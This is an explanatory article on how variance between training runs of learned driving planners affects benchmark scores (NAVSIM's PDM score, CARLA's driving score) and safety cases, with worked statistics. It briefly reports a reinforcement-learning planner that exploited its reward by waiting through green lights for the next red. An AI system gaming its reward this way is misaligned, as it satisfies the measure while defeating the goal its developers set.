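# Safety assurance of learned driving planners: variance between training runs, benchmark scores and consistency in deployment

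## What is a learned driving planner, and what must be shown before it drives?

The planner is the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Other parts detect nearby road users or turn the chosen path into steering and braking. For a long time, engineers wrote planners by hand, as explicit rules or as a cost function that a search procedure minimises. A learned planner does the same job with a neural network trained on recorded drives or in a simulator. Such networks have been on public roads for some years. *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* (Niendorf and Agon, 2021) described one that had become the default planner on the test cars of Woven Planet, now Woven by Toyota.

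An engineer can look up the rule a hand-written planner follows at a red light, but a learned planner is a network with a large set of numerical weights and no such rule to read, so the case for its safety relies heavily on tests. Training also involves chance, so a developer who trains the same network twice, on the same data with the same code, can get two planners that drive differently. It is then unclear how far the test results for one apply to the other.

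### A left turn across traffic

Suppose a car has to turn left at a junction in a country that drives on the right. Its light is green but there is no green arrow, so oncoming traffic has priority. Traffic engineers call this an unprotected left turn. A van is coming the other way, about fifty metres off. The car can turn now, ahead of the van, or creep forward and turn after it passes, and the right choice may depend on a difference of about a second.

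A planner like Woven Planet's takes as input the van's position and speed from the perception software, the lanes from the map, the car's own speed, and the instruction to turn left. It returns a trajectory, which in the system that Niendorf and Agon described is a sequence of positions, velocities, accelerations, orientations and steering commands. Planners repeat this many times a second, so each plan for the left turn is used only until the next one replaces it. Woven Planet also added a thin layer of rules after the network. If the network's plan stopped the car too close to a red light, the rules made it stop farther back. A runtime checker is a component that tests each plan against explicit rules and replaces any plan that fails.

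End-to-end networks instead plan from camera images, often combined with laser-scanner (LiDAR) data, without being given a list of detected objects. The term "end-to-end" once meant a network that went directly from camera images to steering commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it more broadly, for any system whose learned parts serve the final driving task, even if the network also detects objects and predicts their motion.

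If a car with separate modules pulls out in front of a van, an engineer can check whether perception missed the van or the planner misjudged the gap. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) describes this ability to trace errors as a major advantage of modular systems, and its absence as a standing problem for end-to-end ones. But reducing a scene to a list of objects also discards information. In the survey's example, a network could infer the presence of a hidden car at night from the reflection of its headlights, but a list of visible objects would not include that car.

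### Imitation and reinforcement

Most learned planners are trained by imitation learning. The developer collects recordings of human driving and adjusts the network's weights until its output matches what the human did next. The weakness of this method is distribution shift. The recordings mostly contain situations that competent drivers get into. If the car rolls a metre too far into the junction, the network receives a view that hardly any recording contains, so its next plan may be worse, and the errors compound.

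Reinforcement learning needs no human to copy. The network drives in a simulator by trial and error, and an algorithm shifts the weights toward whatever earned more reward. The reward that Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, used for a planner with perfect knowledge of the objects around it is short enough to print:

reward at time t = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RC is the share of the route that the car covered in that time step. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the reward for lesser offences such as speeding. T is a deduction of 1 for a collision or a red-light violation, either of which also ends the drive, so the car can earn no more reward. Earlier designs added up many separate rewards, which planners could exploit. One design rewarded the car for stopping properly at a red light, and training sometimes produced a planner that stayed there through the green to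 wait for the next red.

### Recipe, seed and checkpoint

In many of the training runs in that story, the habit eventually disappeared, although nobody had changed the reward. Three terms help describe such differences between runs. The training recipe is everything the developer fixes in advance: architecture, data, code and settings. The training seed is a number that determines the random choices in one run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Each run produces a checkpoint, a particular set of trained weights, and running the same recipe with another seed produces a different checkpoint.

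Training variance is the difference in behaviour between checkpoints that differ only in the randomness of their training. Test noise is the variation in a single checkpoint's score across repeats of the same test, which can occur because many simulators include randomness. To account for both, Jaeger and colleagues trained most of their planners with five seeds, tested each checkpoint three times, and reported the spread across seeds.

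A car, however, runs one checkpoint, and an average over five seeds describes the training recipe rather than that checkpoint. The developer also keeps producing new checkpoints. Woven Planet's engineers automatically retrained and re-tested their planner at regular intervals, partly to catch regressions, and compared versions side by side in simulation. They changed the recipe as well. Early versions crossed the lane boundary in turns and left the road, and the team fixed this by adding a dataset of turning manoeuvres.

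### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares the planner's output with a recording of a human driver. Suppose the human waited for the van at this junction. The tester gives the planner the scene from before the turn and measures how far its plan departs from what the human did. The recorded car follows the human's path whatever the plan was. In a closed-loop test, the planner's outputs move the car, simulated or real. If the car edges forward, the next input shows the van closer, and in some simulators the van brakes.

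Neither closed-loop nor open-loop testing is clearly better. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, point out that closed-loop tests on real roads are costly, risky and impossible to repeat exactly, while it is hard to make simulators look and behave like real traffic. Open-loop tests run quickly on real sensor data, but they don't check whether the car recovers from its own mistakes. The two kinds of test can also rank the same planners differently.

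Much of the published evidence comes from four pieces of test equipment.

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presented nuPlan, a dataset of 1,282 hours of human driving from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, with a simulator built around it. Its open-loop score measures how closely the planned path matches the human driver's, and its closed-loop scores measure factors such as collisions, progress and comfort.

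*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name, with about 12,000 difficult test moments drawn from the nuPlan recordings. The planner receives the real camera and LiDAR data and returns one four-second plan. A simulator then moves the car along that plan, while the other road users repeat their recorded motion whatever the car does.

CARLA is an open-source simulator of city driving that comes with its own virtual towns, buildings and vehicles (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017, *CARLA*). Researchers use it for closed-loop tests of end-to-end networks because it can generate new camera images wherever the car goes.

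*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that runs in the CARLA simulator. It has 220 routes of about 150 metres each, five for each of 44 traffic situations, including left turns at junctions with and without signals.

NAVSIM falls between the two kinds of test. The plan moves the simulated car, but the planner receives the scene only once, so its actions cannot affect its input.

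### The PDM score

NAVSIM grades each plan with the PDM score (PDMS), whose name comes from a rule-based planner, the Predictive Driver Model. *NAVSIM* gives this formula:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car hits nothing, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits a road user. DAC (drivable-area compliance) drops from 1 to 0 if the car leaves the drivable surface. The rest of the score is multiplied by both NC and DAC, so a zero in either makes the scene's score zero. EP is progress along the route, as a fraction of what the rule-based planner could safely achieve. TTC (time to collision) drops from 1 to 0 if, at any moment, the car would hit something within a set time if it kept its speed and heading. C is 1 if acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within comfortable limits.

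Take the left turn again, with invented numbers. The planner waits for the van and then starts to turn, covering 12 metres where the rule-based planner safely covers 20. Then EP = 12/20 = 0.6, the other four terms are 1, and

PDMS = 1 × 1 × (5 × 0.6 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 12 = 10/12 ≈ 0.83.

If the car had darted across just ahead of the van, making full progress without contact, TTC would have been 0 and the score 7/12, or 0.58. The score would have been 0 if the car had clipped the van.

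The benchmark result is the average score over all scenes, usually multiplied by 100. Holding the current speed and heading scores only 20.6 on the NAVSIM test set, because the builders removed most scenes where this would work. The human drivers in the recordings score 94.8. TransFuser, an end-to-end network that reads cameras and LiDAR, scored 84.0 in 2024. By January 2026, *Driving on Registers* had reported 94.6 for its best camera-only network, 0.2 points below the human drivers.

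Published tables also list the averages of the five terms, but *S2Planner* (2026) warns against putting these into the formula. TransFuser's averages are 97.7 for NC, 92.8 for DAC, 79.2 for EP, 92.8 for TTC and 100 for C, from which the formula gives about 80.1, while the true score is 84.0. The two differ because failures tend to occur in the same scenes. A plan that leaves the road already scores zero for that scene, so its other failures there don't lower the score further. The separate averages don't show which failures occurred together.

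This first version of the score leaves out traffic lights. Cao and colleagues added checks for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping in NAVSIM's second version. They also waived a penalty when the human driver had broken the same rule in the same scene.

### The driving score

CARLA benchmarks use the driving score (DS). In the form that Jia and colleagues adopted, it is the average over all routes of

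DS for one route = route completion × p₁ × p₂ × …

with route completion in per cent and one factor p for each infraction. *SimLingo* (2025) lists the usual factors: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.70 for running a red light. A car that completes 90 per cent of a route scores 90 if it runs no red light, 63 if it runs one and 44.1 if it runs two. Jia and colleagues worked out this example to show how a couple of events can throw the score about on a long route, which is why they made theirs short.

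The multiplication had another side effect. Every extra kilometre put the points already earned at risk, so entrants could do better by parking the car partway. The CARLA team objected that competitors were now looking for the best moment to stop, and changed the formula. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* the penalty is

P = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

where n is the number of infractions of a given type and c its weight. *Safety2Drive* (2025) gives the weights as 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle and 0.40 for a red light. For a single infraction the two versions nearly agree, but four red lights leave 24 per cent of the score under the old rule and 38 per cent under the new one, so a driving score means little unless one knows which version produced it. In both, a car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route without further incident earns 50 points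 out of 100.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A score of that kind ranks planners. Whether a car may drive among people is another matter, and the usual vehicle for settling it is a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The claim is what the developer asserts about the car. The evidence consists of test results, analyses and records. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. For the left turn, a miniature (and invented) safety case might run:

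- Claim: at the mapped junctions of one city district, in dry weather and daylight, the car causes at most one collision per million unprotected left turns.
- Argument: the simulated turns cover the gaps and speeds that occur at those junctions, and the simulator is close enough to the road for its results to carry over.
- Evidence: checkpoint A made three million simulated turns there without a collision.

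The conditions in the claim (district, weather and daylight) form the operational design domain, the setting in which the system is meant to drive. The numbers are consistent, since it takes about three million independent turns without a collision to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million. A sceptic would instead challenge the argument by asking how anyone knows that simulated vans behave like real ones.

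Even if the sceptic is satisfied, the evidence concerns only checkpoint A, and next month the developer may add data, retrain, and load checkpoint B into the car. B may be better on average and still fail a turn that A passed, which engineers call a negative flip. The developer can repeat the three million turns for B, and later for C. Alternatively, the developer can train the same recipe with five random seeds, find that all five checkpoints pass, and argue that the recipe itself is sound. That result gives some reason to trust a sixth checkpoint, but much less protection against a shared failure, a situation in which every checkpoint from the recipe goes wrong, if the simulated junctions don't include that situation. It therefore remains unclear what evidence about one training run, or several, can show about the car on the road.

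## Why do two training runs of the same planner drive differently?

Training changes a network's weights in many small steps, using a procedure called stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples and measures the loss, which is how far the network's outputs are from the recorded ones. It then calculates which way each weight must move to reduce the loss and moves it slightly that way. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a chance event early in a run can affect everything after it.

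### Where chance enters

The program sets the initial weights randomly, because units that start out identical would receive identical corrections and never learn to do different things. Many developers start the image-processing part from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but the layers they add for driving start from random values.

Chance also determines the order of the training data. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla et al. (2019) trained a camera-based network on ten hours of simulated driving, drawing each batch of 120 examples at random. They argue that driving networks are sensitive to this order because frames from one drive closely resemble each other, whereas the usual theory of gradient descent assumes independent examples. Starting the image-processing part of the network from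 ImageNet weights reduced the spread between runs considerably in empty streets but only slightly in dense traffic. The initial weights of that part therefore can't be the main cause of the spread in dense traffic, although the simulator itself was also noisy.

Dropout switches off a random subset of the network's units at each training step so that the network can't rely on a few of them. Augmentation randomly alters the training examples, for instance by flipping or shifting an image. Both add randomness to a run, but augmentation can make runs more alike. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) compared image classifiers trained without augmentation to classifiers trained with augmentation on a fifth of the data. The two groups had the same average accuracy, but the group without augmentation had 3.5 times as much variance between runs.

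Even the arithmetic can vary. A graphics processor (GPU) adds many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change from run to run. The order matters because the processor rounds each result. With four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, while 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. Real training keeps more digits, so the differences are far smaller. Developers can often force a fixed order, usually at some cost in speed. (Rounding can also affect a finished checkpoint once it runs in a car.)

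In reinforcement learning, two runs train on different data because each planner collects its own experience in the simulator. If one planner happens to turn ahead of the van a few times early in training without a collision, its next updates favour turning early, so it does this more often and collects more experience of it. If another planner hits the van on its first attempts, it mostly practises waiting from then on. The habit of sitting through green lights, which only some runs produced, could arise this way.

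### One changed weight is enough

These sources do not always contribute separate shares of the variation, so fixing one of them, such as the data order, may not reduce it. Jordan trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with separate seeds for initial weights, data order and augmentation. Fixing two of the three reduced the variation in short training runs but made no detectable difference in runs of 64 epochs (passes through the data). Across 4,000 runs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.158 percentage points when only the initial weights varied and 0.160 when all three sources did.

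Jordan then trained pairs of networks with identical seeds, but multiplied one weight in one network of each pair by 1.001 at the start. After 128 epochs the two networks gave different answers on 5.14 per cent of the test images, compared with 5.19 per cent for pairs with entirely different seeds. Changing the numerical precision of the first training step had a similar effect, which suggests that GPU rounding alone could produce nearly all of the variation. Jordan's networks classified photographs, but planners learn by the same procedure, and there is no obvious reason for them to be less sensitive.

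A developer can still make a run repeatable by fixing every seed and using deterministic arithmetic. Jordan's program produced the same network every time under those conditions. Repeatability helps with debugging, but it doesn't make the resulting checkpoint safer or more typical of the networks its training recipe produces.

### What the data leave open

Sensitivity explains why two runs end with different weights, but not why the resulting networks often behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training recipe underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that the developer kept out of training. Nothing in training then favors one of these networks over another, so arbitrary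 details such as the seed determine which one a run produces.

The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early case numbers depend almost entirely on β − 1/D. The pairs β = 0.5, D = 5 and β = 0.4, D = 10 both give 0.3, so they fit early data almost equally well but lead to different epidemics later. In their simulation, two such pairs fitted the early cases identically and gave peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

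They also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They tested each copy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on the same photographs with strong artificial damage, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test set | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.9 | 0.1 |
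| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 | 2.4 |

The 50 networks had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary photographs also barely predicted which networks would be most accurate on the damaged ones. Results were similar for 30 larger networks trained on far more data, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on those with changed contrast.

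An invented example shows how this could happen to a planner. Suppose nearly all the oncoming traffic in the recordings travels at about 50 km/h. One checkpoint learns to turn left if an oncoming van is more than 45 metres away, and another learns to turn left if the van is more than 3.2 seconds away. At 50 km/h the two rules are practically the same, so the held-out recordings don't reveal the difference. But a van 50 metres away and approaching at 80 km/h will arrive in 2.25 seconds, so the first checkpoint turns and the second waits.

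D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the data favour the wrong behaviour, so identically trained networks should show the same defect. Codevilla and colleagues describe something close to structural failure in driving. A stationary car in a recording nearly always stays still in the next instant, so a network can learn that low speed means no throttle and then fail to set off again. Comparing checkpoints works well for finding underspecification but poorly for finding structural failures, because all the checkpoints may share the same defect.

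### Feedback from the planner's own driving

In closed-loop driving, each plan affects the planner's next input, so a small difference between two checkpoints can grow from one plan to the next. This doesn't happen with an image classifier, because its answer to one photograph has no effect on the next photograph.

Take a toy model of lane keeping. Let e(t) be the car's distance from the recorded path after t planning steps, and let

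e(t+1) = a·e(t) + 1 cm,

starting from e(0) = 0. The planner adds 1 cm of error at every step. The factor a describes how it responds to the error already there. If a is below 1, the planner steers part of the way back, and if a is above 1, it drifts further out. At ten steps a second, the error develops as follows:

| Time | a = 0.98 | a = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second (10 steps) | 9 cm | 11 cm |
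| 10 seconds (100 steps) | 43 cm | 3.1 m |
| 20 seconds (200 steps) | 49 cm | 25.7 m |

The first car never gets more than 50 cm from the path. The second is almost a full lane away after ten seconds, and it would have left the road or hit something long before it reached the 25.7 metres. An open-loop test can't distinguish the two planners, because it always places the car on the recorded path, where e = 0 and both make the same error of 1 cm. If the recordings contain few cars that are off course, they hardly constrain a, and two seeds can end up on either side of 1. This is underspecification again, but here feedback amplifies the difference between the runs. Two checkpoints that both have a = 1.02 can also diverge if one errs to the left and the other to the right, and after ten seconds they are more than six metres apart.

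*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gave the standard bound on how badly such errors can compound. If a planner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in the situations the human driver got into, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over T steps. At each step, the chance that the planner makes its first mistake is at most ε. In the worst case, that mistake takes the car somewhere the recordings don't cover, and the planner gets every remaining step wrong, of which there are at most T. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.1 if one mistake didn't lead to others.

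The bound uses an ε measured in the situations the human driver encountered, and it assumes nothing about the planner's ability to recover. It also counts every mistake equally, however serious, so it doesn't limit how many centimetres the car can stray from the path. A planner that reliably steers back onto the path will make about Tε mistakes, far below the bound. Two checkpoints with the same ε can therefore make very different numbers of mistakes, depending on what each does after its first one.

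Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) showed this kind of amplification in simulated walking robots in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*. They trained networks to imitate an expert controller and let each network control a robot for up to 1,000 steps. The imitation loss fell smoothly during training, but the reward for walking swung wildly, even from one training step to the next. When they slightly changed the weights of a network that made the robot walk well, the reward changed erratically even though the loss changed almost linearly.

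Block and colleagues made the task as easy as they could. The robot's physics contained no randomness, the expert always did the same thing in the same situation, and the imitator was large enough to copy it. The swings persisted even when every training step used fresh demonstrations, so a shortage of data can't explain them. Two changes that make training less noisy, larger batches and a rapidly falling learning rate (the size of each correction), reduced the swings. This is good evidence that noise in the corrections, amplified by feedback, causes them.

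The effects are probably milder in much of ordinary driving, though, because a car on a straight road is more stable than a walking robot. Block and colleagues also compared neighbouring checkpoints from a single run, not separate seeds. In *Sequence of Expert*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) did find differences between seeds in driving. Their nuPlan planners had nearly the same open-loop loss but differed substantially in closed loop.

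### Go or yield

A small difference between checkpoints can also change the outcome immediately. At the left turn, the van is fifty metres away and travelling at 50 km/h, so it will arrive in 3.6 seconds. Suppose checkpoint A turns whenever it has more than 3.5 seconds and checkpoint B needs more than 3.7. (These numbers are again invented.) The two make the same decision for almost every van, and their average scores on a large test would hardly differ, but for this van A drives into the junction and B stops. A tenth of a second later, one car is moving across the lane and the other is standing at the line, so their next plans start from different inputs.

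Often the result is harmless, and B only arrives a few seconds later. The danger is greatest when a small difference between runs can turn a safe action into an unsafe one. Li and colleagues show a case in which one checkpoint drove into a parked vehicle. When they alternated it with a checkpoint trained from another seed, the car stopped in time. The second checkpoint began to plan a stop while the first was still not reacting to the vehicle, although their plans were one time step apart.

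A planner that outputs a single averaged path has a further problem near the threshold between going and waiting. If half the human drivers in the recordings went and half waited, the path that minimises the average error may lie between the two, with the car creeping halfway into the junction. Many planners avoid this by proposing several paths and choosing the one with the highest score. When the top scores are close, a tiny change in the weights can change which path is chosen.

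### The case that most of the variation is noise

Jordan's main argument, however, is that most variation between normal, completed training runs comes from which examples happen to be in the test set, and that the networks are about equally good.

He trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times at full length. Average accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42 per cent, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. He then divided the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were on average only 0.02 points better than the other runs on the second half, so their advantage barely carried over to images that hadn't been used to select them.

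Jordan's explanation is that each image behaves like a biased coin. On one test image, 36.2 per cent of the networks gave the right answer, and on another 60.7 per cent did. If success on one had nothing to do with success on the other, 21.97 per cent should get both right, and 21.83 per cent did. A network's test score is then the average of 10,000 separate coin tosses, and it varies even if all the networks have the same underlying accuracy. To find out how much real difference remains, Jordan subtracts the variation that the coins would produce:

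variance in underlying accuracy ≈ variance in test score − (1/n²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Here n is the number of test images and pᵢ is the share of networks that get image i wrong. The exact formula multiplies the right-hand side by n/(n − 1), which makes almost no difference for 10,000 images. The observed standard deviation was 0.149 points, and the coins alone would produce 0.145. The remaining variance corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.033 points in underlying accuracy. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimate was 0.034.

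This result is about averages. Networks with equal accuracy still disagree about individual images, as the roughly 5 per cent disagreement between seeds shows. Equal averages therefore give a developer little assurance that the car will handle a particular junction.

Jordan also reports two exceptions, unstable training and distribution shift. When he fine-tuned BERT-large, a language model, 1,000 times on a small dataset, the underlying accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.08 points, against 0.21 for the smaller BERT-base. Under distribution shift, the same 1,000 ImageNet networks had a standard deviation in underlying accuracy of 0.179 points on ObjectNet and 0.257 on a set of sketches, five to eight times the figure for ordinary photographs. On the sketches, about one pair in every 50 runs should differ by more than a point. He could not explain why shift has this effect.

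So Jordan and D'Amour disagree less than it first appears. D'Amour and colleagues also found that randomly scattered errors could account for the differences among their 50 networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs (p = 0.203) but not on ObjectNet (p = 0.002).

Part of Jordan's argument also applies to closed-loop driving. Driving benchmarks are much smaller than image benchmarks, so chance affects their scores more. If each new checkpoint had an even chance of success on 60 of Bench2Drive's 220 routes, and the result on the other 160 never changed, the success rate would have a standard deviation of 1.8 points across checkpoints of identical quality. A gap of two or three points between two seeds is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

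Jordan's formula also works if one treats each route as a single example, since its proof assumes nothing about how a test scores an error. Random events in the simulator that affect routes independently cancel out in the subtraction. The finding that little real difference remains may not carry over to driving, because it comes from experiments in which every network received the same images. In closed loop, each checkpoint's driving affects which situations it meets next. This can cause distribution shift, the condition under which Jordan found real differences. A habit such as late braking would also cause failures on many routes, so those failures would not be independent.

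Codevilla and colleagues compared two checkpoints that differed only in their seed, in dense traffic in a town and weather that the training data did not include. One tended to use more throttle and hit other vehicles more often, frequently from behind. The other crashed less but often stopped when nothing threatened it, and it ran out of time more often. These look like two driving styles rather than random failures. But this is one pair of networks from 2019, and the unfamiliar town was itself a distribution shift, so the comparison can't show how much closed-loop feedback contributed.

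Applying Jordan's formula to many checkpoints of one planner would give a better answer. Neither Codevilla and colleagues nor Li and colleagues did this, and the number of training runs needed is a serious obstacle. Jordan used at least 1,000 networks for each estimate, while Codevilla and colleagues trained twelve for theirs. A variance estimated from twelve runs is typically off by about 40 per cent, even before the subtraction in Jordan's formula.

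## How much do planners vary between training runs?

When two checkpoints trained with the same recipe get different scores, the gap can come from training variance, test noise or both. Repeating the test averages out test noise but not training variance, so a safety argument has to distinguish the two.

### Separating training variance from test noise

Suppose a developer trains k checkpoints from one recipe and tests each of them m times on the same routes. Each score is the recipe's average, plus the deviation of that checkpoint, plus the noise of that particular test. If the deviation and the noise are independent, then

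variance of one checkpoint's average score = σ²(train) + σ²(test) / m

where σ²(train) is the training variance and σ²(test) is the variance between repeated tests of one checkpoint. Here is an invented example with four checkpoints and three tests each.

| Checkpoint | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average | Variance of the three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 64 | 62 | 62 | 4 |
| B | 70 | 66 | 68 | 68 | 4 |
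| C | 63 | 69 | 66 | 66 | 9 |
| D | 59 | 61 | 60 | 60 | 1 |

The variances in the last column average 4.5, so the test noise has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. The four averages have a variance of 13.3, which includes a third of the test variance, or 1.5. Subtracting that leaves 11.8, a standard deviation of 3.4 points. With a single test per checkpoint, the developer would have seen a spread of about 4.0 and could not have separated test noise from differences between checkpoints. Even a hundred tests per checkpoint would leave a spread of about 3.4.

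The subtraction can give a negative number when the test noise is large. In that case the data give no evidence of training variance, though there may still be some.

Everything here refers to one fixed set of routes. The training variance in the formula includes some luck in which routes a checkpoint happens to pass, the effect Jordan found in image classifiers.

### Test noise in CARLA

One of the clearest measurements of test noise comes from *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation* (Klingner, Müller and colleagues), which tested the hand-written program that had produced its training data. This program reads the positions of other road users directly from the simulator. On ten long CARLA routes, it averaged a driving score of 46.8, with a standard deviation of 7.2 over three tests. All of that variation is test noise, because the program has no training seed. Three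 TransFuser checkpoints had standard deviations of 4.6, 2.6 and 4.8 in the same test.

Some of this noise is intentional, since CARLA's pedestrians may step into the road at random moments. Klingner and colleagues also found that they could not run the simulator fully deterministically, so no result was exactly repeatable. Using a few long routes increases the noise. If a car gets stuck at the start of one of ten routes, where it would otherwise have scored 60, the average drops by 6 points.

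Older versions of the simulator were also noisy, so Codevilla and colleagues reported each result as the mean and standard deviation of three runs. Their network succeeded on 24 per cent of drives in dense traffic in an unfamiliar town, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

Test noise also affects which checkpoint a developer keeps. Klingner and colleagues saved a checkpoint every five epochs and kept the one that did best on a set of validation routes. When they repeated one of these validations with a different random seed for the simulator, the choice changed for two of their four training runs. In one of those runs, the newly chosen checkpoint scored 20.5 on the test routes, compared with 26.7 for the original choice.

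NAVSIM should have almost none of this noise, because its traffic is a fixed recording and the same plan always gets the same score. Scores can still vary if the planner uses random numbers to produce a plan, and rounding on the graphics processor might occasionally change a close decision.

### How little three seeds settle

Most studies that report a spread at all base it on three to five seeds. If scores are normally distributed across seeds, the uncertainty in the spread follows from a standard result. For an observed standard deviation s from k seeds, the quantity (k − 1)s²/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where σ is the true standard deviation. This gives a 95 per cent interval for σ:

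| Seeds | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 × s | 32 × s |
| 3 | 0.52 × s | 6.3 × s |
| 4 | 0.57 × s | 3.7 × s |
| 5 | 0.60 × s | 2.9 × s |
| 12 | 0.71 × s | 1.7 × s |
| 20 | 0.76 × s | 1.5 × s |

If three seeds show a spread of 1 point, the true figure could be half a point or more than 6. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because three runs can easily land close together by luck, which makes an erratic recipe look stable. It also assumes a normal distribution, which is optimistic. If one run in twenty goes badly wrong, three seeds will include no such run about 86 per cent of the time, and the table won't show the problem.

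Comparing two recipes takes more runs than people tend to expect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5 per cent level, a developer needs roughly

k ≈ 16 × σ² / δ²

seeds for each recipe. If the difference is as large as the standard deviation, that means 16 seeds each. If it is half as large, it means 64.

### Twelve runs of CILRS

The best-known early figures come from Codevilla and colleagues, who trained their camera network, called CILRS, twelve times. They tested it on a benchmark of their own, NoCrash, which has 25 routes at each of three levels of traffic. A drive succeeds if the car reaches its goal in time without a collision. They published a "variance" of the success rate for each level:

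| Traffic | Random initial weights | Started from ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 23% | 4% |
| Regular | 26% | 12% |
| Dense | 42% | 38% |

Their formula for it is

Var(π) = E_D[Var_I(π | D)] + Var_D(E_I[π | D])

Here π stands for the policy's score, I for the random initial weights and D for the training data, including the order in which the network sees them. The first term measures how much the score varies with the initial weights when the data are fixed, averaged over the data. The second measures how much the average score shifts when the data or their order change. The formula has no term for test noise, so any noise left in the scores counts as training variance.

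The percentages are most plausibly variances in squared percentage points. Dense traffic would then have a standard deviation of √42 ≈ 6.5 points with random initial weights and √38 ≈ 6.2 with ImageNet weights. The 42 per cent figure can't be the variance of a success rate measured from 0 to 1, because that variance can't be much above 0.25, and 42 per cent is 0.42. However, Codevilla and colleagues write that the success rate "can change by up to 42%", which sounds more like a range than a variance.

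A later replication supports this reading. In *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving*, Behl, Chitta and colleagues (2020) trained CILRS from ImageNet weights with five seeds and found a standard deviation of 7.1 points in dense traffic. If 38 were the range of twelve normally distributed runs, the standard deviation would be nearly 12.

### One seed twice as good as another

In that replication, the planners trained from the five seeds succeeded on between 17 and 34 per cent of all drives. In dense traffic, their success rates were 0, 2, 4, 4 and 18 per cent. Someone who trained only one planner could have reported a success rate in dense traffic of 0 or 18 per cent, depending on the seed.

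Behl and colleagues compared CILRS with their own planner, Hybrid, which reduces the camera image to a map of six classes, such as road, vehicle and red light. The driving network receives only this map. Hybrid's overall success rate was 58.0 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, compared with 25.6 per cent and 6.2 points for CILRS. They concluded that simplified images greatly reduce the variance between seeds.

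We can estimate how much of either spread is due to chance from the number of drives. At each level of traffic, each checkpoint made 50 drives, covering 25 routes in each of two kinds of weather. If a checkpoint succeeds with probability p and the drives are independent, its success rate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/50). This is an upper limit for independent drives, because routes that every checkpoint passes or fails add no noise. It already includes simulator noise.

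| Traffic | CILRS: observed spread | CILRS: most that chance gives | Hybrid: observed spread | Hybrid: most that chance gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 8.7 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Regular | 6.2 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Dense | 7.1 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Overall | 6.2 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

CILRS checkpoints seem to differ in quality. If they didn't, five seeds would produce an overall spread of 6.2 points only about one time in a hundred. Most of the evidence comes from dense traffic, mainly from the one seed that reached 18 per cent there. For Hybrid, chance could explain all of the variation between seeds. Its checkpoints may still differ, but five seeds and 50 drives are too few to show it.

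The evidence for the claimed reduction in variance is weaker than it looks. With five seeds each, two recipes with the same true spread would produce a ratio at least as large as 6.2 to 2.8, in one direction or the other, about one time in six. In dense traffic, where collisions are most likely, the spread barely fell. Behl and colleagues also divided each standard deviation by the mean, which makes the improvement look larger because Hybrid succeeds more than twice as often. The five seeds were for Hybrid's driving network, and the trained image-processing part was apparently the same each time, so the comparison may leave out some of the randomness of training.

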